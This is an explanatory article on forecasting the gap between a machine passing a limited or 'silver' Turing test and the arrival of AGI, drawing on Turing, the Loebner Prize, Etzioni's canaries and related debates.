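# Forecasting the Lag Between a Limited Turing Test and Artificial General Intelligence

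## What is being forecast, and where did the question come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the broad range of intellectual work that humans do. People who forecast its arrival often look for a milestone that should come shortly before it. One candidate is passing a limited Turing test. In a Turing test, judges converse with hidden humans and machines and try to tell which are the machines. A limited version makes the machine's task easier by restricting the length of the conversation, its topics, its medium or the expertise of the judges. The lag is the time between a machine passing such a test and the arrival of AGI. Since 2020, a few dozen forecasters have publicly estimated it.

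*How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed*, a question whose full title goes on to ask about "an AGI system", opened on 7 May 2020 on Metaculus, a website that collects and combines its users' predictions. Forecasters can enter and revise their answers until 1 January 2030, and Metaculus is scheduled to settle the question on 1 January 2075. If a machine passed the test only on the last day for forecasts, a lag of more than 45 years would not have ended by the settlement date. Few participants seem to expect such a long lag. The combined estimate of the 41 people who have taken part is about 1.3 years.

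The question's wording, dates and number of forecasters are firmly established, but its title names two events without defining them. "Silver" almost certainly refers to the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs, which reserved that medal for success in a text-only test and never awarded it. Metaculus used the same standard in its question on "weakly general AI", an easier form of AGI. One of that question's criteria is a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize", as quoted in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), a forum discussion. The meaning of "an AGI system" is less clear because Metaculus has run more than one AGI question, with different criteria.

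### Turing's game and Turing's forecast

The British mathematician Alan Turing devised the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game for a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to work out which is the man and which is the woman. All answers are typed so that the interrogator can't hear their voices. The man tries to cause a wrong identification, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

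Because the questions are typed, the test excludes physical appearance and abilities but can cover nearly anything else. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer to the sum comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. The rules allow such errors. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing Turing's paper in a 2004 collection, points out that the computer may do everything possible to make the interrogator misidentify it, including denying that it is a computer or answering a multiplication question slowly and with a plausible error.

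Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. He measured capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, so 10<sup>9</sup> means a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes. The Manchester computer of his day had about 165,000, roughly one six-thousandth as many.

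This forecast already described a limited test. Five minutes is short, and an average interrogator has no special skill at exposing machines. The pass mark is also lenient, because the machine needs to fool the interrogator in only three games out of ten. An interrogator who is right 70 per cent of the time is still doing much better than random guessing, which would be right half the time.

Many later accounts mistake these numbers for the rules of the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage, the time allowed and the number of exchanges as adjustable settings that Turing fixed only for his prediction. He never prescribed a duration or a number of games, and scholars still disagree about the scoring. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three readings. Some scholars take the 70 per cent figure as the pass mark, others require the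 machine to convince interrogators more often than chance would, and others, including Copeland, compare the interrogator's accuracy with accuracy in the original game between a man and a woman. A machine could pass on one reading and fail on another with the same transcripts, so the start of the lag depends on a scoring rule that Turing left open.

Turing also described other versions of the 1950 game. In a much narrower one from 1948, the interrogator plays chess against a program and against a person and tries to tell them apart. In 1952 he proposed a jury whose members each question a single hidden player, human or machine. But he noted that jurors afraid of the embarrassment of being fooled might answer "machine" every time without proper thought.

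Copeland also stresses that Turing offered a criterion for thinking, not a definition of it. Success in the game is arguably enough to show that a machine thinks, but failure shows little, because a machine might think in a way so unlike a human's that any interrogator would spot it at once. AGI could therefore arrive before any machine has passed as a person, which would make the lag negative.

### Judges, confederates and the adversarial form

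Later writers usually call the interrogator a judge, and the human the judge compares with the machine a confederate. How hard a test is depends a good deal on what the judge and confederate are trying to do. Judges who make small talk learn little, and a confederate who answers in a bored or odd way can make the machine look good by comparison.

An adversarial Turing test removes that slack. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters who published their own AGI timelines, call a test adversarial if the judges try in good faith to unmask the AI and the confederates try in good faith to show that they are human. Metaculus's stricter AGI question, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, focuses on the judges, who must ask interesting and difficult questions that favour the human participants during a two-hour conversation that can include text, images and audio. An adversarial test is close to what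 Turing described, since his interrogator knew that one of the players was a machine and his human player had the job of helping to expose it.

The pass mark in Samotsvety's adversarial test is less severe than the word "adversarial" suggests. At least half of the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least a third of the confederates. With ten judges and six confederates, the AI would pass if five judges each rated it more human than two of the confederates, even if all ten judges rated it less human than the other four.

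### Why forecasters need a stricter definition of AGI

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, describes developing AGI as one of the central aims of AI research since the field began at Dartmouth in 1956. Defining AGI as a system that can do "the broad range of intellectual work that humans do" is good enough for conversation, but a forecast needs an event that observers can recognise and date. Reasonable people could disagree for years over whether a system qualified if it wrote software better than most professionals but failed at tasks that an office junior manages.

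IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* recounts that for decades people considered the Turing test nearly impossible to pass and a strong indicator of AGI. Some forecasters still define AGI by it. Samotsvety say AGI will have arrived when someone develops a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a human in the top 5 per cent who can consult experts on various topics. They concede that this definition is flawed, because judges might still be able to tell that a system is a machine long after its capabilities and economic value had become very high.

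The choice of AGI definition changes what the lag measures. Under Samotsvety's definition, the lag is the time between passing an easy Turing test and passing a very hard one, and much of it could be spent removing small giveaways in conversation. The ability to pass the silver test is one of Metaculus's criteria for weakly general AI, so with that definition the lag could be zero but hardly negative. Under a definition based on economic output, it could be positive, zero or negative. A forecast of "1.3 years" therefore means little without a stated definition of AGI.

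### How a forecasting platform works

Metaculus uses written conditions, called resolution criteria, to decide when and how to settle its questions. Forecasters who want to score well have to predict the outcome under those criteria, which may differ from what the title suggests. In the 2023 forum discussion, a reader asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when GPT-4 already seemed to exceed it. Erich Grunewald replied that the question was "not actually forecasting weak AGI" but a specific set of criteria. His point is fair, and it limits what an outsider who has read only the title can learn from any of these forecasts.

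The simplest questions have a yes-or-no answer, and forecasters give a probability. An early one about a limited test was Metaculus' *Will an AI successfully masquerade as human for 20 questions by 2017?* Its 177 forecasters gave a combined probability of 35 per cent, and it resolved "No".

When the answer is a date or a quantity, forecasters spread their probability over a range of values. Half of the combined probability lies on either side of the community median. A quarter lies below the lower quartile and a quarter above the upper quartile, so the crowd gives even odds that the answer falls between the quartiles. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) had a median of July 2031, with quartiles at May 2026 and June 2037. The eleven-year spread is as informative as the median, and the number of forecasters, only five, is perhaps more informative than either.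 Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous", meaning that the criteria could not settle it, probably because the contest no longer existed. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* reports that the contest last ran in 2019.

The lag question asks for the interval *A* − *T*, where *T* is the date on which a machine passes the silver test and *A* is the date on which AGI arrives. Most questions about AI milestones ask for a single date. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) is typical, with a median of 10 May 2029 in one copy of the page. Someone who comes to believe that all AI progress will run five years late should move both dates by five years and leave the lag unchanged. The lag depends on how much work remains once a machine can pass a limited Turing test.

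Open Philanthropy's approach to forecasting when AGI will arrive starts from an imaginary person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much research effort and computing power went into AI each year, and that AGI has not yet arrived. This person knows nothing about milestones, whereas the lag question centers on one. The question is worth asking only if passing the test provides information that elapsed time and research inputs do not.

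An interval is also harder to settle than a date, because both events have to happen and a dispute over either definition can leave the result in doubt.

Asking forecasters for the lag directly can give a different answer from asking them for the two dates and subtracting the median for the test from the median for AGI, which gives an implied lag. Suppose a forecaster thinks three scenarios are equally likely. In the first, a machine passes the test in 2026 and AGI follows in 2027; in the second, the dates are 2028 and 2040; in the third, they are 2030 and 2031. The median date is 2028 for the test and 2031 for AGI, so the implied lag is three years. But the lags in the three scenarios are one, twelve and one years, so the median lag is one year.

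Turing's own predictions imply a lag of half a century or more between the limited test and the unrestricted one. In 1950 he predicted that a machine would succeed at the five-minute game in around 2000. In 1952, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he predicted that a machine would need at least 100 years to pass the unrestricted test, which means 2052 or later. This estimate of the lag is rough, because he made the two predictions two years apart and the unrestricted test is not AGI by any current definition. Still, he evidently did not think success in the five-minute game would mean that a machine was close to passing the unrestricted test.

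### Where the question came from

Metaculus had been asking about AI milestones for more than three years when the lag question opened. In January 2017 it launched a series of 16 questions with a post titled *When will AI arrive?*. According to the post, credible researchers' estimates for human-level AI ranged from ten years to "never". Metaculus planned to break the problem into well-defined questions, track the predictions over time and weight them by each forecaster's record. Some questions covered practical tasks, such as autonomous trucking, speech transcription and general assembly work by robots. Others covered games, from poker to football. The rest covered tests of AI itself, including an exam in which a machine would have to outdo three capable humans, and the writing of programs as capable as human AI programmers.

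The Turing test belonged to that last set, and the series addressed it through the Loebner Prize. A regular contest with its own judges spares a forecasting site from having to decide whether a machine has passed, but relying on the contest became a problem when it ended. The lag question avoids most of this problem, at least in its title, which refers to passing the silver test rather than winning the medal. A machine can meet that standard without a Loebner Prize to enter, though somebody then has to judge whether some other test was equivalent.

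Four days earlier, on 3 May 2020, Barnett (2020) had asked Metaculus users a related question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, about a public wager between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. That question has since drawn 525 forecasters, and a question about the silver test itself, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, drew 791. Far fewer people, 41, have forecast the lag.

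About ten weeks before the lag question opened, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni raised a similar idea in *MIT Technology Review*. He was looking for "canaries", early signs that AGI was near. As quoted in *Response to Oren Etzioni*, he thought the full Turing test was a poor canary and limited versions of it were more useful. The timing suggests that the Metaculus question may have drawn on his article, but does not establish it.

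## Why would a limited Turing test give warning of AGI?

A milestone is useful as a warning of AGI only if it comes well before AGI. The full Turing test may be passed too late, so Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, preferred limited versions in his February 2020 article, *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his own AGI forecasts, reprinted the article in *Response to Oren Etzioni*, with his objections between the paragraphs.

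### Etzioni's four canaries

Etzioni was answering writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argue that a superintelligent AI could threaten human existence. He thought people could speculate about that endlessly, so he asked instead what would alert us that superintelligence was near, which evidence might settle. Coal miners used canaries to detect bad air before it harmed people. Etzioni's canaries are fundamental new capabilities that AI would acquire on the way to human level, and a canary collapses when a program acquires one of them.

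He ruled out the full Turing test because he thought a machine that people can't tell from a human in conversation has already reached human level. He added that many computer scientists expect superintelligence to follow quickly, so a warning at that stage would come at about the time the danger began.

He ruled out games for a different reason. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat human champions at the board game Go, Etzioni credited DeepMind's team, because they had framed the problem and designed the solution, while the machine "merely ran the algorithm". Applying such a success to another task takes years of further human work. Even AlphaZero, which learned to play world-class Go in a few hours, had not substantially broadened its scope since 2017.

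The same reasoning led Etzioni to his first canary, a program that formulates its own learning problems. People who want to learn to drive decide what to practise, notice their mistakes and adjust. In machine learning, human engineers choose the problem, label the data and define success, leaving the program to find statistical patterns. He compared such programs to baby penguins, which eat fish their parents have caught and digested. He also named self-driving cars as a canary, but only once they drive as well as people, including in unusual situations. Another was an AI doctor that could not only read scans but also interview patients, consider complications and consult other doctors.

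Etzioni's remaining canary was a limited Turing test. In the informal version he described, someone talks to a voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa for a few minutes about everyday things. Etzioni told Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa answered, "I don't know that one." He had adapted the question from Winograd schemas, puzzles in which a reader needs some knowledge of the world to work out what a pronoun refers to. A person sees at once that "it" means the trophy. The canary would fall when Alexa could hold "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic".

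Unlike the silver test, Etzioni's version has no confederate, and Alexa doesn't have to pass for a person. He was looking for understanding, whereas judges in a contest like the Loebner Prize decide which player seems human, so a program could do well at one and badly at the other.

John Etchemendy, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, interviewed Etzioni for Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020). Etchemendy argued that the programs that do well in Turing tests rely on misleading people, for example by changing the subject when they can't give a sensible answer, so passing a test of any finite length might show only that the programmers were clever. Etzioni agreed about the tests that people had run, and repeated the journalist John Markoff's remark that they measure human gullibility. If he had to give a Turing test, he would start with the whole SAT, the American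 college entrance exam, including the essays, before turning to films and the weather. He would also want the machine to make the same mistakes as humans. Etchemendy called this "the Etzioni test" and pointed out that it was far more elaborate than anything Turing had described.

Etzioni's concession weakens the case for the silver test as an early warning of AGI. He trusted a short conversation because it quickly exposed Alexa's lack of understanding, but it can do so only if judges ask the right questions. A reader of Kokotajlo's post made a similar point about Winograd schemas. Because developers can tailor a system to a fixed format, this reader would be far more impressed by a machine that survived questioning from an expert who knew about the schemas than by one that scored at human level on them.

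### How much time would be left?

Etzioni concluded that preparation could wait, because if a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" before human-level AI to design off-switches and identify red lines that AI should not cross. Until then, he thought, worrying about superintelligence distracted people from existing problems, such as AI's effect on employment and discrimination in criminal sentencing and credit scoring. He also rejected the argument that the stakes are so high that people should act even if the probability is tiny. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should act as if God exists because the alternative risks everlasting hell. He wrote that such reasoning can justify almost anything, since one could just as well imagine a God who punishes Christian acts.

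Kokotajlo agreed that progress in games was far from conclusive evidence, and that human-level AGI would be close once a machine could formulate its own learning problems, work as a doctor or hold a rich conversation. But he drew the opposite conclusion, that if AGI is close when a canary falls, people who have waited for the canary have little time left to prepare. Preparation might take several years or even many, and he thought it naive to suppose that off-switches and red lines would be enough.

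He illustrated the point with the pandemic then beginning. Someone could have argued against funding the Centers for Disease Control, the American public health agency, by saying that a small local epidemic would always come before a pandemic and the money could wait until then. A local epidemic is an early sign, but it comes too late to start building the capacity to respond. As for Pascal's wager, Kokotajlo replied that the chance of AGI arriving soon might be small but was much larger than the chance of a car accident on any given day, and people still fasten their seat belts.

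A reader of the post suggested another reason to start early. Researchers may need to work out which of several routes to AGI would be easiest to make safe, and the answer is useful only if they have it long before AGI is near.

Kokotajlo also accused Etzioni of contradicting himself by treating AGI as near and the remaining time as ample. This seems slightly unfair. Etzioni did ask what would show that superintelligence was "around the corner", but neither he nor Kokotajlo put a number on the interval. An interval of fifteen years would largely vindicate Etzioni, while one of eighteen months would vindicate Kokotajlo. Their dispute depends on the length of the lag, which is why the Metaculus question of May 2020 matters. If its median of about 1.3 years is right and preparation takes two years, anyone who waited for the silver test before preparing would have a more than even chance of running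 out of time.

Etzioni has a partial answer. He told Etchemendy that if a canary fell, AI was much closer than people had thought, and that until then the danger was hypothetical and perhaps decades or centuries away. He said he was not suggesting complacency, and he wanted research on natural language and human-AI cooperation to continue. On this view, society could prepare a little now and much more once a canary fell. That seems reasonable, though it abandons the idea that all preparation can wait. It also depends on there being enough time to prepare between a canary's fall and AGI, and Etzioni gave no evidence that there would be.

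Kokotajlo complained about this lack of evidence more generally. Etzioni had presented his question as concrete and empirical, but choosing canaries means guessing the order in which technologies will arrive, with no earlier AGI to learn from. In Kokotajlo's view, Etzioni relied on intuition when he could have argued from the history of other technologies.

### Would people recognise the warning?

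Etzioni assumed that people would notice a fallen canary and respond. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already argued that no event would have this effect.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned apathy did so only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky explains that people try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, and the others are doing the same. Visible smoke is a better sign of a fire than a ringing alarm is,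 but the alarm ends this hesitation because everyone in the building knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment.

Yudkowsky expected signs that AGI was approaching, but no clear warning. He pointed out that even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they achieved it two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

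AI researchers may be no better at predicting progress. At a conference where most members of a distinguished panel agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them and a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, on which a recent system had scored between 50 and 60 per cent. Within months, researchers had a system that scored about 70 per cent, still below the predicted limit but much closer to it. A reader of Kokotajlo's post reported that OpenAI's GPT-2 had similarly raised the best score for language models from 63 to 71 per cent, compared with about 92 per cent for humans. Alexa's failure with the trophy was therefore a poor guide to what the best systems of early 2020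 could do.

Yudkowsky's most relevant argument about a limited Turing test is that the impressive tasks machines master first will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated, because nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but Yudkowsky thinks they mainly learned that a machine can play chess without general methods. AlphaGo impressed him more because its techniques seemed more general. Still, he could not say whether victory at Go reliably precedes AGI by ten years, since finding out would require watching a thousand Earths go through similar events and counting how often it did.

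People could argue in the same way over a limited Turing test. Some would take a pass as a sign that AI was nearly human, and others would conclude that a few minutes of conversation had been easier than it looked. Etzioni described an earlier false alarm, when the Logic Theorist, an early AI program, proved a theorem from *Principia Mathematica* and people thought that human-level intelligence must be imminent. Yudkowsky predicted that even in the last years or months before AGI, some experts would still object that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation with a human.

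Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that people need an alarm. Grace (2021) points out that real fire alarms often fail to make people leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm also rang. Her *Beyond fire alarms* also lists risks that people have treated with great caution, including climate change, the ozone hole, recombinant DNA and nuclear weapons. None of them seems to have had a single moment when it became acceptable to worry. Concern grew as evidence accumulated, discussion spread and a few people risked embarrassment by speaking up early. Grace expects the same to happen with AI, though she admits that this process may not be enough.

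Her argument supports Etzioni's position. A canary can be useful if it changes the estimates of people who are paying attention, even if it doesn't convince everyone at once, and several canaries falling one after another would change those estimates further. Yudkowsky may still be right that institutions would respond slowly, but that is a weaker claim than saying no event could provide useful evidence.

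He also observed that nobody who wanted to wait for an alarm had said what it would be, how much time it would leave, and which projects should start only then. Etzioni came closer than most, naming the alarms and the projects, but he described the time remaining only as "ample".

### Finding milestones on which others depend

In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, then researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, set out a more systematic way to choose canaries. They cite Etzioni's article but use the word somewhat differently, to mean a milestone that many later ones depend on. They start from the idea that capabilities often arrive in sequence and that some unlock many others. For example, stochastic gradient descent, a method for training neural networks, arguably helped lay the foundation for unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech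 recognition.

The method combines causal graphs with expert elicitation, which means collecting experts' judgements in a structured way. It starts with an event of interest, such as the arrival of human-level AI. Researchers interview or survey experts from many fields and ask each only about what they know. A machine-learning researcher might describe the limitations of methods she uses every day, while a psychologist might name human abilities that machines lack. Overcoming each limitation then becomes a milestone.

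The experts next arrange the milestones in a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. They can draw their own graphs and merge them through discussion, or build one as a group and vote when they can't agree. Finally, they choose as canaries the milestones that have many outgoing arrows or are bottlenecks for an important later milestone.

To illustrate the method, Cremer and Whittlestone applied it to high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that performs at the level of an average human adult on the key cognitive measures required for economically relevant tasks. They used interviews from an earlier study, in which 25 experts from fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience had described the main limitations of current machine learning. The experts named more than thirty, among them causal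 reasoning, common sense and reading comprehension. Cremer and Whittlestone then drew the graph themselves and picked out three candidate canaries:

- Abstract representations that a system can break into parts and recombine. They expected these to support grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
- Flexible memory, the ability to store, retrieve and revise knowledge. A system that learns continually has to find what it stored earlier and change it as new data come in. A system that receives rewards long after it acts has to remember what it did.
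- The ability to use concepts that correspond to nothing directly visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

They call the graph "far from definitive". The 25 experts did not draw it, so it does not represent their consensus.

Conversation is not one of the three candidates. The graph shows grammar as something that better representations would make possible, and the same is probably true of much else a machine needs to pass as human. A limited Turing test is therefore hard to count as a canary in Cremer and Whittlestone's sense, since later capabilities don't depend on a machine having fooled a judge. Fluent conversation might still be an early symptom of abilities that lead to AGI, just as a canary's reaction is an early sign of gas in a mine. But it can also have other causes, such as the evasive tricks that worried Etchemendy.

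Conversation plays a more direct role in Cremer and Whittlestone's other example, election manipulation. They suggest poor language skills may limit the influence of social media bots, because people often leave a chat when they realise they are talking to a bot. A machine that could pass as human for a few minutes would remove much of this obstacle, even if AGI were still decades away.

Cremer and Whittlestone say their graphs are likely to be least reliable for broad, abstract events such as human-level AI. They also warn that a wrong graph could focus attention on the wrong research, and that a good one could speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on. They would still rather monitor some canaries that turn out to be false positives than miss an important development.

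Cremer and Whittlestone are also more careful than Etzioni about time. They acknowledge that their approach assumes a delay between milestones and that a canary capability could sometimes lead to very rapid progress. Their graph doesn't include durations, so even if every arrow were correct, it would show the order of events but not the length of the lag.

### What a useful canary needs

A useful canary, or early warning sign, must usually appear before AGI does and seldom appear unless AGI follows. People must also be able to recognize it and have enough time to act before AGI arrives.

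Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much the first two requirements matter. Let *p* be the probability that AGI will arrive within five years, as estimated before anyone knows the result of the limited test. Let *a* be the chance that a machine has passed the test by now if AGI is that near, and *b* the chance that a machine has passed if AGI is further away. After a pass, the probability of AGI within five years is

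*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

For illustration, if *p* is 10 per cent and *a* is 80 per cent, AGI is less than five years away on 100 of Yudkowsky's thousand Earths, and a machine has passed the test on 80 of those. If *b* is 40 per cent, a machine has also passed on 360 of the other 900, so AGI is near on 80 of the 440 Earths with a pass, or 18 per cent. If *b* is only 5 per cent, the number of misleading passes falls to 45, and AGI is near on 80 of the 125 Earths with a pass, or 64 per cent.

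The table shows the same calculation for three values of *b*, along with the estimate if no machine has passed. All the figures are illustrative.

| Chance of a pass if AGI is not near (*b*) | Probability of AGI within five years after a pass | Probability if no machine has passed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 18% | 4% |
| 20% | 31% | 3% |
| 5% | 64% | 2% |

With these numbers, raising *a* does little to improve the warning. Even if a machine were certain to have passed whenever AGI was near, a *b* of 40 per cent would keep the estimate after a pass at 22 per cent. The warning is weak mainly because of misleading passes, so the objections about trickery and easy tasks matter most.

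The value of *a* matters more for Etzioni's claim that people can relax while the canaries are still standing. If *a* is 80 per cent, the absence of a pass cuts the estimate from 10 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent. But Copeland's point about inhuman thinking implies that AGI might arrive before any machine has passed, so *a* could be lower. If *a* were 40 per cent and *b* 5 per cent, the estimate would fall only to about 7 per cent.

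Nobody knows the true value of either number, and this has mattered more since language models began passing conversational tests in 2025. AGI has no track record from which to estimate *a*, but there is some history for *b*. Theorem proving and chess both once looked like signs of general intelligence, and machines succeeded at both long before AGI was near. Two examples chosen with hindsight can't establish a rate, but they suggest that 5 per cent is optimistic for a test that a program might pass by changing the subject.

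A more demanding test would lower *b*. Longer conversations, expert judges and questions from the SAT would catch programs that rely on evasion. But machines would pass such a test later, leaving less time before AGI. At one extreme, machines would pass the full Turing test, as Etzioni understood it, only once AGI had arrived, so it would give no false alarms but also no time to prepare. At the other extreme, machines might pass a very easy test decades too early for anyone to learn much from it. The case for a limited Turing test requires a level of difficulty between the two at which a pass is both informative and early.

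Bayes' rule can't show whether the warning would be early enough. Given a 64 per cent chance of AGI within five years, AGI could arrive next month or in the fifth year, and governments could do far more to prepare in the second case.

The main strength of a limited Turing test as a warning of AGI is its visibility. The test needs only judges, confederates and a text connection, and the organisers can publish the transcripts. Checking whether a program formulates its own learning problems would be much harder, and a laboratory could build such a program without telling anyone. Yudkowsky put a significant probability on a scenario in which outsiders see little sign of AGI until it arrives, much as most people learned of the atomic bomb from the news about Hiroshima.

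Even an easy test can give warning only if somebody runs it. Without a regular contest like the Loebner Prize, a machine might be able to pass for months or years before anyone recorded a pass. The measured lag would then be shorter than the time between the capability and AGI, and people would have less warning than they could have had.

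## What counts as passing a limited or silver Turing test?

What counts as passing a limited Turing test depends on the limits its organisers choose. The organisers of the Loebner Prize set limits for their first contest, held at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, offered the prize, the psychologist Robert Epstein organised the event, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett headed the prize committee. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber served as a referee and later attacked the competition as a whole in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

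### The contest of 1991

The committee spent almost two years planning. It realised early on that no program had any chance in Turing's original test, so it added two restrictions. Each program and each confederate had a single topic, and the judges had to keep to it. Judges also had to talk naturally, as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". The organisers advertised in a newspaper for judges and confederates, asking for little beyond typing ability, and chose people with no special knowledge of computer science.

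Ten judges were supposed to question six programs and four confederates for about fifteen minutes each. Because of faulty rented computers, only two confederates could take part, and press deadlines cut each conversation to about seven minutes. Every judge then ranked the eight players from least to most human and drew a line in the ranking between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. The rankings decided the prize, and the lines showed which players the judges had misidentified.

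On average, the judges ranked both people above all six programs. The best program, Joseph Weintraub's, had "whimsical conversation" as its topic. It won $1,500, and five of the ten judges classified it as human. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a confederate who discussed Shakespeare, for a machine, at least one because she knew too much.

Weintraub's program fooled five judges out of ten, which would later have been enough for the silver medal, using methods from the 1960s. Much of its conversation resembled ELIZA's. ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program of 1965, picked out keywords and repeated people's sentences back to them with the pronouns changed. When a judge complained about the weather and asked for a joke, Weintraub's program made a stock remark about the weather and then asked why the judge needed to tell it "now you think you're ready for some fun". Weintraub advertised it as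 the first program to pass the Turing test, and apparently stopped only after Dennett threatened legal action.

### Shieber's objections and Loebner's reply

Shieber attributed much of this success to the restrictions. At the press conference he asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program. Weintraub first suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then suggested asking the same question several times, but the rule against trickery forbade both.

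The choice of topic also protected the program. Whimsical conversation is a style of talking, so nonsensical replies fit the topic. Shieber compared the program to PARRY, Kenneth Colby's simulation of a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts could tell PARRY from real patients no better than chance, perhaps because they expected paranoid people to give evasive and irrelevant answers.

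Shieber also found a small bias in the scoring. The judges knew that at least two players were human, and after an equipment failure only two were. A judge who mistook a person for a machine therefore had to count at least one machine as human. Epstein replied that this could have forced only two of the eight times that judges mistook a program for a person, and that three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for a person had ranked it above at least one human player. Shieber attributed those three mistakes to the topic. He had attributed only one or two errors to the scoring, so he and Epstein nearly agreed about its effect.

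The restrictions were hard even to state. To decide what a judge could ask about Washington, the referees imagined talking to a stranger on an aeroplane. It seemed odd to ask whether there were many marmosets in Washington but acceptable to ask whether there were many in the Washington zoo, although one referee wanted to exclude the zoo question too because it strayed from the topic of the city. During the contest, a judge asked Clay why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson", and the referees worried about whether the question was still about Shakespeare.

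Shieber's broadest objection applies to any limited test. He argued that a test easy enough for existing programs will reward superficial tricks, while a test that demands real intelligence will be far too hard for them. To show why an annual contest makes this worse, he imagined a yearly prize for human-powered flight founded in 1492. A man with springs on his shoes wins the first year, and everybody spends the next year building bigger springs. The useful work, which is the study of anatomy and birds, happens outside the contest and has no visible effect on it. He contrasted this with the Kremer Prize, which the industrialist Henry Kremer founded in 1959 for a human-powered flight around a half-mile figure of eight. A team won it in 1977 without any new basic science.

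In *Why a Loebner Prize*, Loebner replied that people had discussed Turing's test for decades without running it. He had once hoped to write an intelligent program himself, but realised that even if he succeeded, he would have nowhere to prove it. He insisted on holding the contest and giving an award every year so that entrants would compete with each other and could count on a reward. He also suggested that an early attempt to fly with springs might have advanced the study of stress and strain.

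This is a fair defence of holding the contest, since research often has unexpected benefits. It doesn't make the result useful as a warning of AGI, because a better result could look like progress towards AGI without being any, just as a bigger spring would look like progress towards flight.

Loebner eventually agreed with Shieber about the restrictions. The contest dropped them in 1995, and judges could then raise any subject and ask trick questions. In *Letters*, a reply to a critical article in the magazine Salon, Loebner (2003) called the old limit on conversation a "horrible rule" and asked how the contest now differed from the exercise Turing had described. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had given one answer in 2001, when he told a journalist that the test should not be a "one-night affair" in which a program fools some of the people some of the time.

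### Bronze, silver and gold

The contest eventually had three levels of award. Each year, the program that the judges found most human won the bronze medal and a cash prize, typically $2,000 to $3,000, even if it performed poorly. The International Herald Tribune (2001) reported that the silver medal and $25,000 were for a program that could fool half the judges in a text conversation. For the gold medal and $100,000, a program also had to deal with sound and images.

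Loebner based the gold standard on his reading of Turing. In an email to Harnad, *Re: Turing Test question* (Loebner, 2001), he explained that he thought Turing had intended a more general test than people recognised. He had also wanted to include robotics, but the prize committee would not agree. After the whole committee resigned, he added the audiovisual requirement, which caused such an uproar among AI enthusiasts online that he lacked the strength to go on to robotics.

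The silver test is limited mainly by its medium and length. It doesn't restrict the topic or the judges' tactics. By 1998, AI experts made up half the judging panel, partly to stop programs from winning with ELIZA's tricks.

News reports disagree about what silver requires. IOL's *UK university holds AI test* describes a longer test than usual in which at least half the judges are fooled. The BBC (2015) instead gave fooling half the judges as the requirement for the $100,000 prize, and added that the competition would end once someone won it. Most descriptions of silver involve a text conversation and fooling half the judges, so that is the safest definition to use in a forecasting question.

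### What the 2018 finals demanded

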